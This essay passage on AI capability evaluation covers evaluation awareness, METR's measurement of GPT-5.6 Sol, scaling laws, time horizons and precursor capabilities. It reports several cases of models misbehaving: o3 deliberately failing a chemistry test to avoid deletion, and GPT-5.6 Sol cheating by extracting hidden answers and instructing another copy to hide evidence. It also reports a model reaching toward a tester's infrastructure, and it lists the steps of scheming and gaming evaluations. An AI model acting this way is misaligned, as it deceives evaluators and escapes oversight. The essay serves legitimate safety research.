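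Researchers often count how often a model mentions the test in its written reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models had.

These counts can be badly misleading. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Between the same two models, the share of interactions in which the model disclosed that it knew fell from 11% to 2.3%. Anyone who counted only disclosures would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths, when it had risen. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming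 in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such disclosures extremely rare in its own tests, but warns that the models were probably sometimes aware without writing it down.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report, describes a broader behaviour called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. The largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this more than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, but very rarely when OpenAI gave it past conversations with real users and had it write the last reply. Tests built from realistic material like this may be one way to avoid the problem, but they are better suited to studying ordinary behaviour than rare and dangerous skills, which few users' conversations would call for.

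### Does awareness change the score?

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites experiments in which adding remarks about being tested to open-weight models' reasoning had little effect on their answers. In another study it cites, such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. A third study found that models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without mentioning the tests.

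Most of this research is about whether a model behaves more safely when it thinks someone is testing it, and much less is about whether it hides what it can do. To hide a capability well, a model has to know that it is in a test and work out what the test measures and which result would suit it.

There is at least one clear case of a model failing a test on purpose. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test with a note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. O'Brien reports that o3 worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing set, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. The setting was artificial, and a single case does not show how often a model would do this in an ordinary evaluation.

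GPT-5.6 Sol was less skilful at gaming one of Apollo's tests for underperformance. According to the news site Forkast, it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring in about 70% of the samples where it tried to game the test, so its strategy did not help it. This is somewhat reassuring, but the strategy could work if the model guessed correctly.

Underperformance is hard to prove because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, evaluators have to measure it against the model's true capability, which they may not know. They can find the true capability of a password-locked model by entering the password, but with a real model they would already need to know what the evaluation was meant to find out.

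For now they depend heavily on reading the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. This works only while models write down what they are thinking and cannot easily disguise it. OpenAI tests whether they can disguise it by telling them to change their reasoning in some way, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of around 5,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 1.3% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The rate is still very low, but OpenAI says it is investigating the increase.

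### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also make its score too high. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. OpenAI had given METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and the model's unedited reasoning. METR ran its standard set of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

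METR detected more cheating in the model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment, or uses a method that the task ruled out, instead of solving the problem. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

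The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. An attempt in which the model cheated does not show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure therefore understates the model's ability if it could have, and counting it as a success overstates that ability if it could not. When METR left these attempts out, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide. The figure above 270 hours is also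 well beyond the range in which METR thinks its tasks give reliable measurements. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement of what the model can do.

Other testers have seen similar behaviour. AISI once gave a model a security task that was impossible because of a mistake in the set-up. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test infrastructure, which triggered a security alert. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some attempts.

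METR nevertheless said it did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would make fully automated AI research possible, or that the model met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. Its reasons were that neither the other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared with it nor the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested a model far ahead of the rest.

### Does METR's conclusion follow?

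An earlier result allows a rough check. About seven months before, METR had estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, and described it as on trend. Going from there to 11.3 hours takes about two doublings, while 71 hours would take nearly five and 270 hours more than six and a half, or almost one a month. If progress continued at roughly its earlier pace, the lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, is the most believable. According to Transformer, that estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

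But this argument makes little use of the test, because the trend was already known and would have supported the same conclusion if METR had never had access to the model. The trend is a good reason to expect a new model to be close to the line, but it cannot show that a particular model is, and an evaluation should be able to catch a model that has jumped well ahead. If evaluators use the trend to choose between three readings, they will tend to choose the one that fits it, and may then add that reading to the record as further support for the trend.

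The earlier estimate had an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, and the standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol has an interval of 5 to 40 hours. These intervals allow for anything from no progress between the two models to five doublings. Both extremes are unlikely, but we can infer little from the two measurements alone about how fast capabilities were growing.

The other benchmarks are better evidence because they measure the model itself and could have contradicted the trend. METR's summary does not list the scores it saw, but OpenAI later published results for several tests of AI research skills. In one, models had to find 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments that had each taken its researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.6 Sol did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of the difficult ones. In another, models had five hours and one chip to improve a small open model through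 further training. GPT-5.6 Sol again did better than GPT-5.5, but it often fell back on a narrow set of strategies and could not yet reliably design and carry out a full training plan.

Outside testers found a similar improvement in computer security. GPT-5.6 Sol completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5. The security company Irregular gave it 197 difficult problems in current software and hardware, and it solved 19. GPT-5.5 had solved 11 of 205. These improvements are real, but they seem smaller than you would expect if the model's abilities had grown 24-fold. However, security is only partly relevant to AI research, and the most directly relevant results came from OpenAI.

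All these scores are still only lower bounds on what the model can do. Agreement between several tests is weaker evidence that the model lacks a capability when the same elicitation mistake could have lowered every score.

METR's conclusion seems likely to be right, mainly because there was so much room for error. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below its High threshold for self-improvement, which is itself lower than Critical. A model that struggles with a five-hour training project is probably a long way from doing a research laboratory's work by itself, so METR could have been wrong by a fair amount without changing its answer. But the conclusion rests on a general judgement that the danger was still far off, not on a measurement of how far. As models approach the threshold, the trend that is now evidence of safety will start to become evidence of danger, and an uncertainty of 11 to 270 hours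 will be too large to accept.

How much a result proves also depends on the terms of the evaluation. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it did not change any conclusions or the tone because of their review. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

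### Fewer visible faults

METR focused more on what the model could do than on whether it would pursue harmful aims, because it thinks limited capability is still the more important protection against a catastrophic loss of control. It did see some bad behaviour, including cheating and attempts to conceal misconduct. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence.

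METR found this somewhat reassuring because the behaviour was fairly open and OpenAI had caught it. That suggests OpenAI would also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train the model on how its written reasoning looks, since such training could teach a model to leave its intentions out of that reasoning.

By the same reasoning, METR says that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Within months, in September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI presents this as a real improvement, which it had sought by changing the model's training at several stages, but says that evaluation awareness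 limits what its tests can show. A better-behaved model would be expected to receive fewer flags, but so would one that had become better at getting past the monitor. METR thinks evaluators cannot tell these two explanations apart in the usual pre-release tests, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

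## Can benchmark trends and scaling laws give advance warning?

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, and it relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to interpret them. Flight-test engineers also rely on a trend when they extend a damping curve to the next planned speed. AI researchers could extend several curves in the same way. The oldest relates training computation to a model's errors in predicting text. Newer ones track the length of the tasks that models complete, or an index combining their scores on many benchmarks.

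### The power law

During pre-training, a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.69 to about 50%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls with training compute along a power law, as long as the model and its training data grow together:

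L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

C is the compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the measurements. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Later versions of the law add a constant, since no model can predict text perfectly.

A developer can fit this curve to small models and extend it to a large one. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Flutter engineers have no equally good method, since their estimates become accurate only near the speed at which flutter begins.

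Loss is predictable because it is an average over a vast number of tokens. An insurer can predict fairly well how many of a million customers will die next year, but not which ones. Similarly, a specific ability may affect so few tokens that the average hardly changes when a model gains it. For example, the GPT-4 report describes a reasoning test called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 did far better than all of them.

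### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. One example is three-digit addition, on which smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero before the score jumped at 13 billion parameters.

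Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came largely from the scoring. If an answer earns a point only when every digit is right, a model that gets all but one digit right scores the same as one that writes nonsense. When Schaeffer and his colleagues counted the wrong digits instead, the models improved smoothly. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large set of benchmarks depended on one of two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

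A ten-step task again shows the effect, since the whole task succeeds with probability p^10 when each independent step succeeds with probability p:

| Success on each step | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole task | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% |

An evaluator who scores only complete tasks sees almost no successes until the model gets each step right 70% of the time. By 95% per step, the model completes the task more often than not. Scoring each step instead shows a steady rise throughout.

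The jump is still dangerous despite Schaeffer and colleagues' result, because an attacker needs the whole task to work. Going from 3% to 60% success matters greatly to the attacker, however gradually the separate steps improved. The result does offer hope of a warning, if evaluators can find a partial score that rises first.

To predict a model's success on a task from its success on each step, forecasters would need to know the steps in advance and be able to test each one. The steps would also need to be about equally hard. Suppose a model always completes nine of a task's ten steps and never completes the tenth. Its average is 90% per step, which would suggest a 35% chance of completing the task, but its real chance is zero. If training then fixes the tenth step, the chance rises from zero to 100% while the average rises by only 10 points.

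Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, also found abilities for which smoother scoring did not remove the jump. On some tests, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a certain value. Loss could give good warning if someone knew that value beforehand, but the researchers found it from models that had already passed it.

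### What the loss curves of 2026 show

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss for this kind of warning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's own measurements and argued that loss should inform safety standards shared by all developers. The proposal includes limits that developers would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, without knowing what they will be.

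A forecast of a model's loss gives some warning, but evaluators can't tell from it what to test for. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

The measurements, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 tested on text from OpenAI's own codebase, also show that a smooth trend can steepen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend in January 2026 would have expected a year's improvement at the new rate to take about seven years. The power law can still be correct, because it relates loss to compute for a given training method. It does not predict how much compute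 developers will use next year or how much their methods will improve. Mowshowitz notes that part of the apparent acceleration could be an artefact, since there was little test text and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens.

A more serious problem is that loss is measured before reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki with Anthropic's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The response calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but lists drawbacks to using it as a limit. The Japanese news report oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from it for OpenAI's models, alongside scores on a combined index that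 Anthropic maintains:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss, yet o1 and o3 score higher on the index. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss hardly changed while the score rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss.

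A developer can also change the loss without changing what the model can do. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test text, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but might miss subtler ones. Davidmanheim points out that even without such tricks, a single numerical limit would treat Anthropic and OpenAI differently, because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token.

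### Training compute

Compute is easier to check than loss, because a developer knows before a training run starts roughly how many operations it will take. Regulators have used compute for this reason. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Such a figure works as a warning only if a given amount of compute keeps producing about the same capability. Kaplan reports that it does not, because algorithmic progress has contributed the most to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the operation count includes reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10^26.

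Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. A compute limit set safely below what a dangerous capability requires could therefore be well above that requirement two years later.

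Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. When one company trains models a few months apart with the same methods, a larger training run is a good reason to expect a more capable model, but training compute is a poor way to compare models from different years.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is based on tasks rather than on training. METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and later used it for GPT-5.6 Sol.

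METR asks skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and security tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^a]

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. If h is 4 hours and a is 1, the curve gives the model an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task.

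The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works. A 4-hour horizon also does not mean that the model has an even chance of solving every 4-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months. Time horizon was the closest thing AI had to a damping curve, because it had a long record, a natural unit and a steady trend.

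However, the rate depends on which tasks are in the suite. When METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although none of these models had changed.

Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative shapes lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Fitting one curve to every task can also lower a model's estimated horizon even when its results improve. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) describes how editing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed reduces its estimated horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

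### Running out of long tasks

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The best model at the time of the forecast had a horizon of about 5 hours. The long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra guessed 24 to allow for recent acceleration. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That increase should have taken almost nine months at the long-run rate, but Anthropic released the model two and a half months after the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative.

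The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it is hard to tell how much of the jump was real. The low end would mean almost no progress. The suite had too few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. METR had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. The news site The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

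Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new family of larger Anthropic models, passed that point with a horizon of at least 16 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The next month, METR could not robustly estimate the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A suite of short tasks measures models' abilities well until they can do even its longest tasks. After that, it gives only a lower bound on what they can do. METR can add longer tasks, but each one takes people days or weeks to do, and the models keep improving in the meantime.

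A model's time horizon on software tasks is also a poor guide to other kinds of danger. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, according to one of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026). Nobody could infer a model's skill in a biology laboratory from its skill at repairing programs.

### Many benchmarks in one number

A combined index gets around the ceiling by bringing in harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. Ho and colleagues built one by assuming that every score depends on the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty:

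score = 1 / [1 + e^(−a(C − D))]

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If a is 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so the two are 3 units apart.

A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link them, much as chess ratings can compare two players who have never met. Epoch AI now maintains the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in it, with most models tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

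The index rose roughly in a straight line over time, even though the fitting procedure used no dates or information about compute. From April 2024 onwards, the best score grew about 90% faster than before, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the index, the time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. All three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual programming problems, with only five attempts and no outside tools.

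A single score also may not show which tasks a model is good at. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the index, at 166. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that it led on mathematics but not on software engineering.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend line

Anthropic's own version of the index has the same form but probably uses more benchmarks, including internal ones. In its safety report on Claude Opus 4.7, the company fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its earlier frontier models, which had risen by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, so the line would have predicted that score about five months too late.

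Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview but scored lower. Its score was only about 1 point above the old trend line, which is within the margin of error. If Opus 4.7 had been the only new model, there would have been no reason to suspect a change in the trend.

Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend depends on the index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that outsiders estimated the model to be on trend on Epoch's version of the index. Epoch's trend line covers all developers and had already steepened in 2024, while Anthropic's covered only its own models.

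Later Anthropic models suggest a steeper line rather than a single jump. They appear in a graph in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the report. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the graph in several ways and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. The post also refers to a trend of 29 points a year. At that rate, Anthropic's models would gain 10 points in about four months, compared with nearly nine months on the old line.

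People disagree about the cause. Many observers think that AI has begun to speed up its own development at Anthropic. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the rate of improvement of OpenAI's models had similarly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it, and suggests that Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. The graph has too few points to show which explanation is right, but the answer matters for forecasts. A one-time change of method should lead to a new steady rate, while AI that improves AI could make the rate keep rising.

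People outside an AI company also see its trend line late. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic had not released, and that the newest, from November 2026, scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

### Does any measure have equal units?

Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability works like temperature, where a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. A higher score usually means a more capable model, but the scores don't show how much more capable one model is than another.

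The time horizon is the plainest example of how the choice of unit changes the apparent size of an advance. Lewis quotes 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If each minute counts as an equal amount of capability, the 426-minute gain between them was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. If each doubling counts equally, the gain was about 1.3 doublings, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

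Doublings of AI time horizons may not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

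A combined index has the same weakness, because its units come from the formula that converts benchmark scores into capability. Other formulas would fit the scores about as well but put different distances between the models. The index's numbers are also a convention. Epoch first gave GPT-5 an index value of 2.7 and later, on a new scale, 150.

Lewis also suspects that the acceleration of 2024 was partly an artifact of the tests. METR's shortest tasks are single actions, and its longer ones need many actions in a row. As in the ten-step example, steady improvement on single actions would produce a much faster rise on the longer tasks. Epoch's index added many new reasoning benchmarks at about the same time. If Lewis is right, the two measures agree because they share a flaw. Lewis's explanation fits the data, but so does Epoch's simpler one, that reasoning models improved faster.

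Many decisions do not need a scale with equal units. A rule that requires stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain test works on any scale that puts the models in the right order. A METR author argues that the exact horizon of any one model was never the main result. Horizons have grown by a factor of thousands, so even large errors in single estimates change the long-run growth rate very little, and that rate can be used to predict when models will reach a given horizon.

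This reply works for long-range planning, but it is much weaker for a decision about the next model. Suppose a developer is worried about a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and its best model is at 12 hours. The remaining 3.8 doublings would take about two years at the long-run rate of 196 days per doubling, or about 11 months at the rate since 2024. The developer would also have to assume that the next model will follow the trend, which Mythos Preview did not do on Anthropic's own index.

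AI developers cannot turn a capability index into a "distance to danger" because they have no theory of how the index changes, and nobody has found the score at which a model becomes dangerous. Even if Epoch's index had perfectly equal units, a developer whose model scored 166 would not know whether the danger was at 170 or 250. The flutter margin also falls unevenly, but engineers can turn it into a distance because they have a theory of how it falls and know that flutter begins at zero.

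### How the three candidates score on the six conditions

| Condition | Loss and training compute | Time horizon | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Measurable at the present step | Yes, and predictable before a large run | Yes, up to about 16 hours | Yes |
| 2. Changes early enough to act | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 3. Theory or record ties it to harm | No | No | No |
| 4. Known value at which harm begins | No | No | No |
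| 5. Still holds after the test | Partly | No | No |
| 6. Independent of the tester and of the model's response | Partly | No | No |

On the second condition, all three usually rise or fall over months or years, which gives developers time to prepare in a general way. But each has also changed pace without warning, and loss hardly moved during some of the largest gains from reinforcement learning.

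All three fail the third condition because they have been linked only to other test scores. A model with a lower loss or a longer horizon tends to do better on benchmarks, but no one has shown that real harm follows at a predictable value of these measures, as engineers have shown for zero damping. Setting the value in the fourth condition would also require a known link to harm.

The fifth condition applies differently to the measurements and to what people infer from them. A base model's loss on a fixed text stays the same as long as its weights do, but post-training can make the system built on it far more capable. Time horizons and index scores themselves go out of date, since a better scaffold or a larger token budget can raise them the day after they are measured.

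Loss does best on the sixth condition, because measuring it doesn't require finding the right prompt. A developer can still change the measured loss through its choice of tokens, training data and test text. Time horizons and indices depend on elicitation, and a model that underperforms on purpose or cheats will distort both.

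## Do weaker capabilities appear before dangerous ones?

A time horizon or a combined index covers many abilities at once, so it cannot show how close a model is to one particular danger. Testers can also start from the danger and work out what a model would have to be able to do first. Evaluators call these weaker or partial abilities precursor capabilities. If they reliably appear before the dangerous capability, a developer who finds them in today's model has time to prepare for a later model that has it.

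### What a burglar has to learn first

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) illustrates the idea with a thief who wants to rob a vault. The thief has to pick locks, which takes skill with tools and knowledge of how locks work. The thief also needs more basic abilities, such as seeing or feeling the vault and holding the tools. Each of these is a "but for" skill, meaning the robbery would be impossible without it. The idea comes from nuclear safety, where engineers draw trees of the events that could lead to an accident.

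Pistillo and Stix, who work at Apollo Research, apply this to scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with its developers' aims. Their list of precursors, shortened here, runs from the most basic to the most worrying. The model can:

1. reason about itself, and achieve goals
2. reason that others can affect it and that it can influence them
3. reason that others have power over it, that its goals differ from theirs, and that it could pursue its own goals covertly
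4. reason that discovery would make success less likely, and that it needs to evade or weaken oversight
5. achieve goals covertly, lie about its capabilities, and pretend in tests to share its developers' goals
6. do these things under strong oversight
7. game evaluations without anyone noticing.

Weaker capabilities are supposed to appear first because the dangerous ones depend on them. For example, a model cannot reason about weakening people's oversight unless it can reason that people can affect it.

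Pistillo and Stix want developers to report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as an internal evaluation finds it. In 2024, developers mostly published such results on or after the day of release. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o in May and its safety report in August. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) adds that companies could attach a specific safeguard to each precursor, instead of waiting for a single threshold near the end.

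Pistillo and Stix say the list is an illustration, and it is hard to tell when a model has reached a given item. OpenAI's o3 deliberately failed a chemistry test, which looks like lying about its capabilities, but one such case does not show that the model has reached every earlier item. Once a model can lie about its capabilities, which is the fifth item, testers can no longer trust its results on the sixth and seventh.

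### Early-warning evaluations

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper led by Google DeepMind, was an early argument for testing models for dangerous abilities. New models often have abilities that their developers did not foresee, so a company could create a model skilled in deception or weapons design without trying to. Shevlane and colleagues expect the greatest risk to come from several dangerous abilities in combination, which is a reason to test for each ability separately as well as the combination.

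Google DeepMind now uses the term "early-warning evaluations" for tests that should raise an alert while a model is still short of a dangerous level. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the usual procedure for this kind of test:

1. Work out how future models could cause harm.
2. Decide which weaker abilities would appear first.
3. Design tasks that stand in for those abilities.
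4. Try to get the current model to do the tasks.
5. If it succeeds, stop development or release until precautions are in place.

Looking for precursors in models that are still harmless is, in one way, the closest thing in AI to flutter testing, in which engineers measure damping at speeds where the aircraft is still safe. Sometimes the order of abilities is fairly obvious. For example, Barnett and Thiergart expect a model to manage basic programming before it can write complicated software with a hidden back door.

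### Two assumptions and two ways to fail

Early-warning evaluations depend on dangerous abilities having precursors that testers can measure, and on testers detecting those precursors before the dangerous abilities appear. Barnett and Thiergart consider both assumptions poorly supported.

The first assumption can fail, as the example of the thief shows. A thief who bribes a guard for the combination doesn't need to pick locks, so a security team that watched only for locksmiths would get no warning. An AI model might likewise reach a dangerous result by a method that nobody listed, perhaps one that no person would use. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might notice biological threats that people miss. They argue that researchers understand too little about how abilities arise to prove that one must come before another.

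The second assumption can fail if the tests are too far apart. Suppose a developer tests a model each time its training compute has grown fourfold. If the dangerous ability needs eight times as much compute as the precursor, at least one test will fall between the two. If it needs only twice as much, a test will fall between them about half the time, because a fourfold increase is two doublings. A better algorithm or further post-training could also take a model from the precursor to the dangerous ability with no more compute.

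More frequent testing solves that problem but does not help if the precursor and the dangerous ability arrive together. This could happen if both depend on a third ability. For example, a model that gets better at noticing and correcting its own mistakes might improve at short security tasks and at long attacks in the same training run. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model could go from having few of the precursors to having all of them over a small increase in scale.

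A weaker ability and the more dangerous one it is meant to warn of can also appear together without any further training. The Naptime scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a buffer overflow test from 5% to 71% without changing the model. If a developer had been using that test as an early warning of a more dangerous kind of attack, the new scaffold might have brought out both abilities on the same day, in a model that customers were already using. A developer that spaces its tests by training compute would have had none scheduled for that day.

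A missed precursor matters less when the danger is misuse by criminals, because the developer can still test the finished model and decide not to release it. That test may come too late if the danger is a model that acts harmfully on its own.

### How late would testers notice?

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. It places all dangerous abilities on one scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and uses four quantities:

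- yₜ is the level that the newest AI model has really reached, which nobody knows.
- ŷ is the highest level that any test has detected.
- y* is the level at which someone wants an alarm.
- r(y) is the sensitivity of the tests at level y, or how readily they detect an ability of that level when the model has it.

An AI model fails every test above its real level, so ŷ is never higher than yₜ. If the tests have the same sensitivity k at every level, the chance that they have detected the crossing of y* is

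P = 1 − e^(−k(yₜ − y*))

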